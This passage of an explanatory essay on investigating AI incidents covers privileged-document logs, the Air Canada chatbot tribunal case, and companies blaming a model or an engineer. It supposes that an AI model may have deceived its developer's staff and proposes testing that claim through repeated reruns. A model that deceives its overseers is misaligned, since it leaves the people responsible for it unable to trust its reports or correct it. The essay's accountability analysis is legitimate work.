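Companies can also withhold legally privileged documents without acting suspiciously. The Alabama Attorney General's Office allowed OpenAI to withhold them if it listed each document's author, recipients and date, and the reason the law protects it. Withholding a listed document shouldn't count as refusing access, but deliberately leaving a withheld document off the list should.

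### Blaming the model

Suspecting the model early makes it easier for a company to blame the model instead of itself. Air Canada's chatbot once wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took the airline to a Canadian tribunal, Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.

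An AI company may have a better argument, because its model may really have deceived its staff. Investigators can test this by rerunning the model under the same conditions. If the behaviour never appears in 200 independent reruns, its true rate is probably below about 1.5 per cent, which makes the company's explanation much less convincing, though it could still be true.

A company should also face consequences for blaming its model. If it says the model deceived it, it is admitting that it supplies a deceptive model, so it should have to restrict that model for every customer and warn them all. Investigators can still ask who chose the agent's permissions, who set up its monitoring and who approved its release.

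Some companies will be tempted to blame the engineer who set the agent's permissions instead of the model, because a popular model can earn far more than it costs to replace an engineer. Her best defence may be a rerun in which the agent does the same thing with narrower permissions, which is possible only if somebody preserved the original model and its settings.
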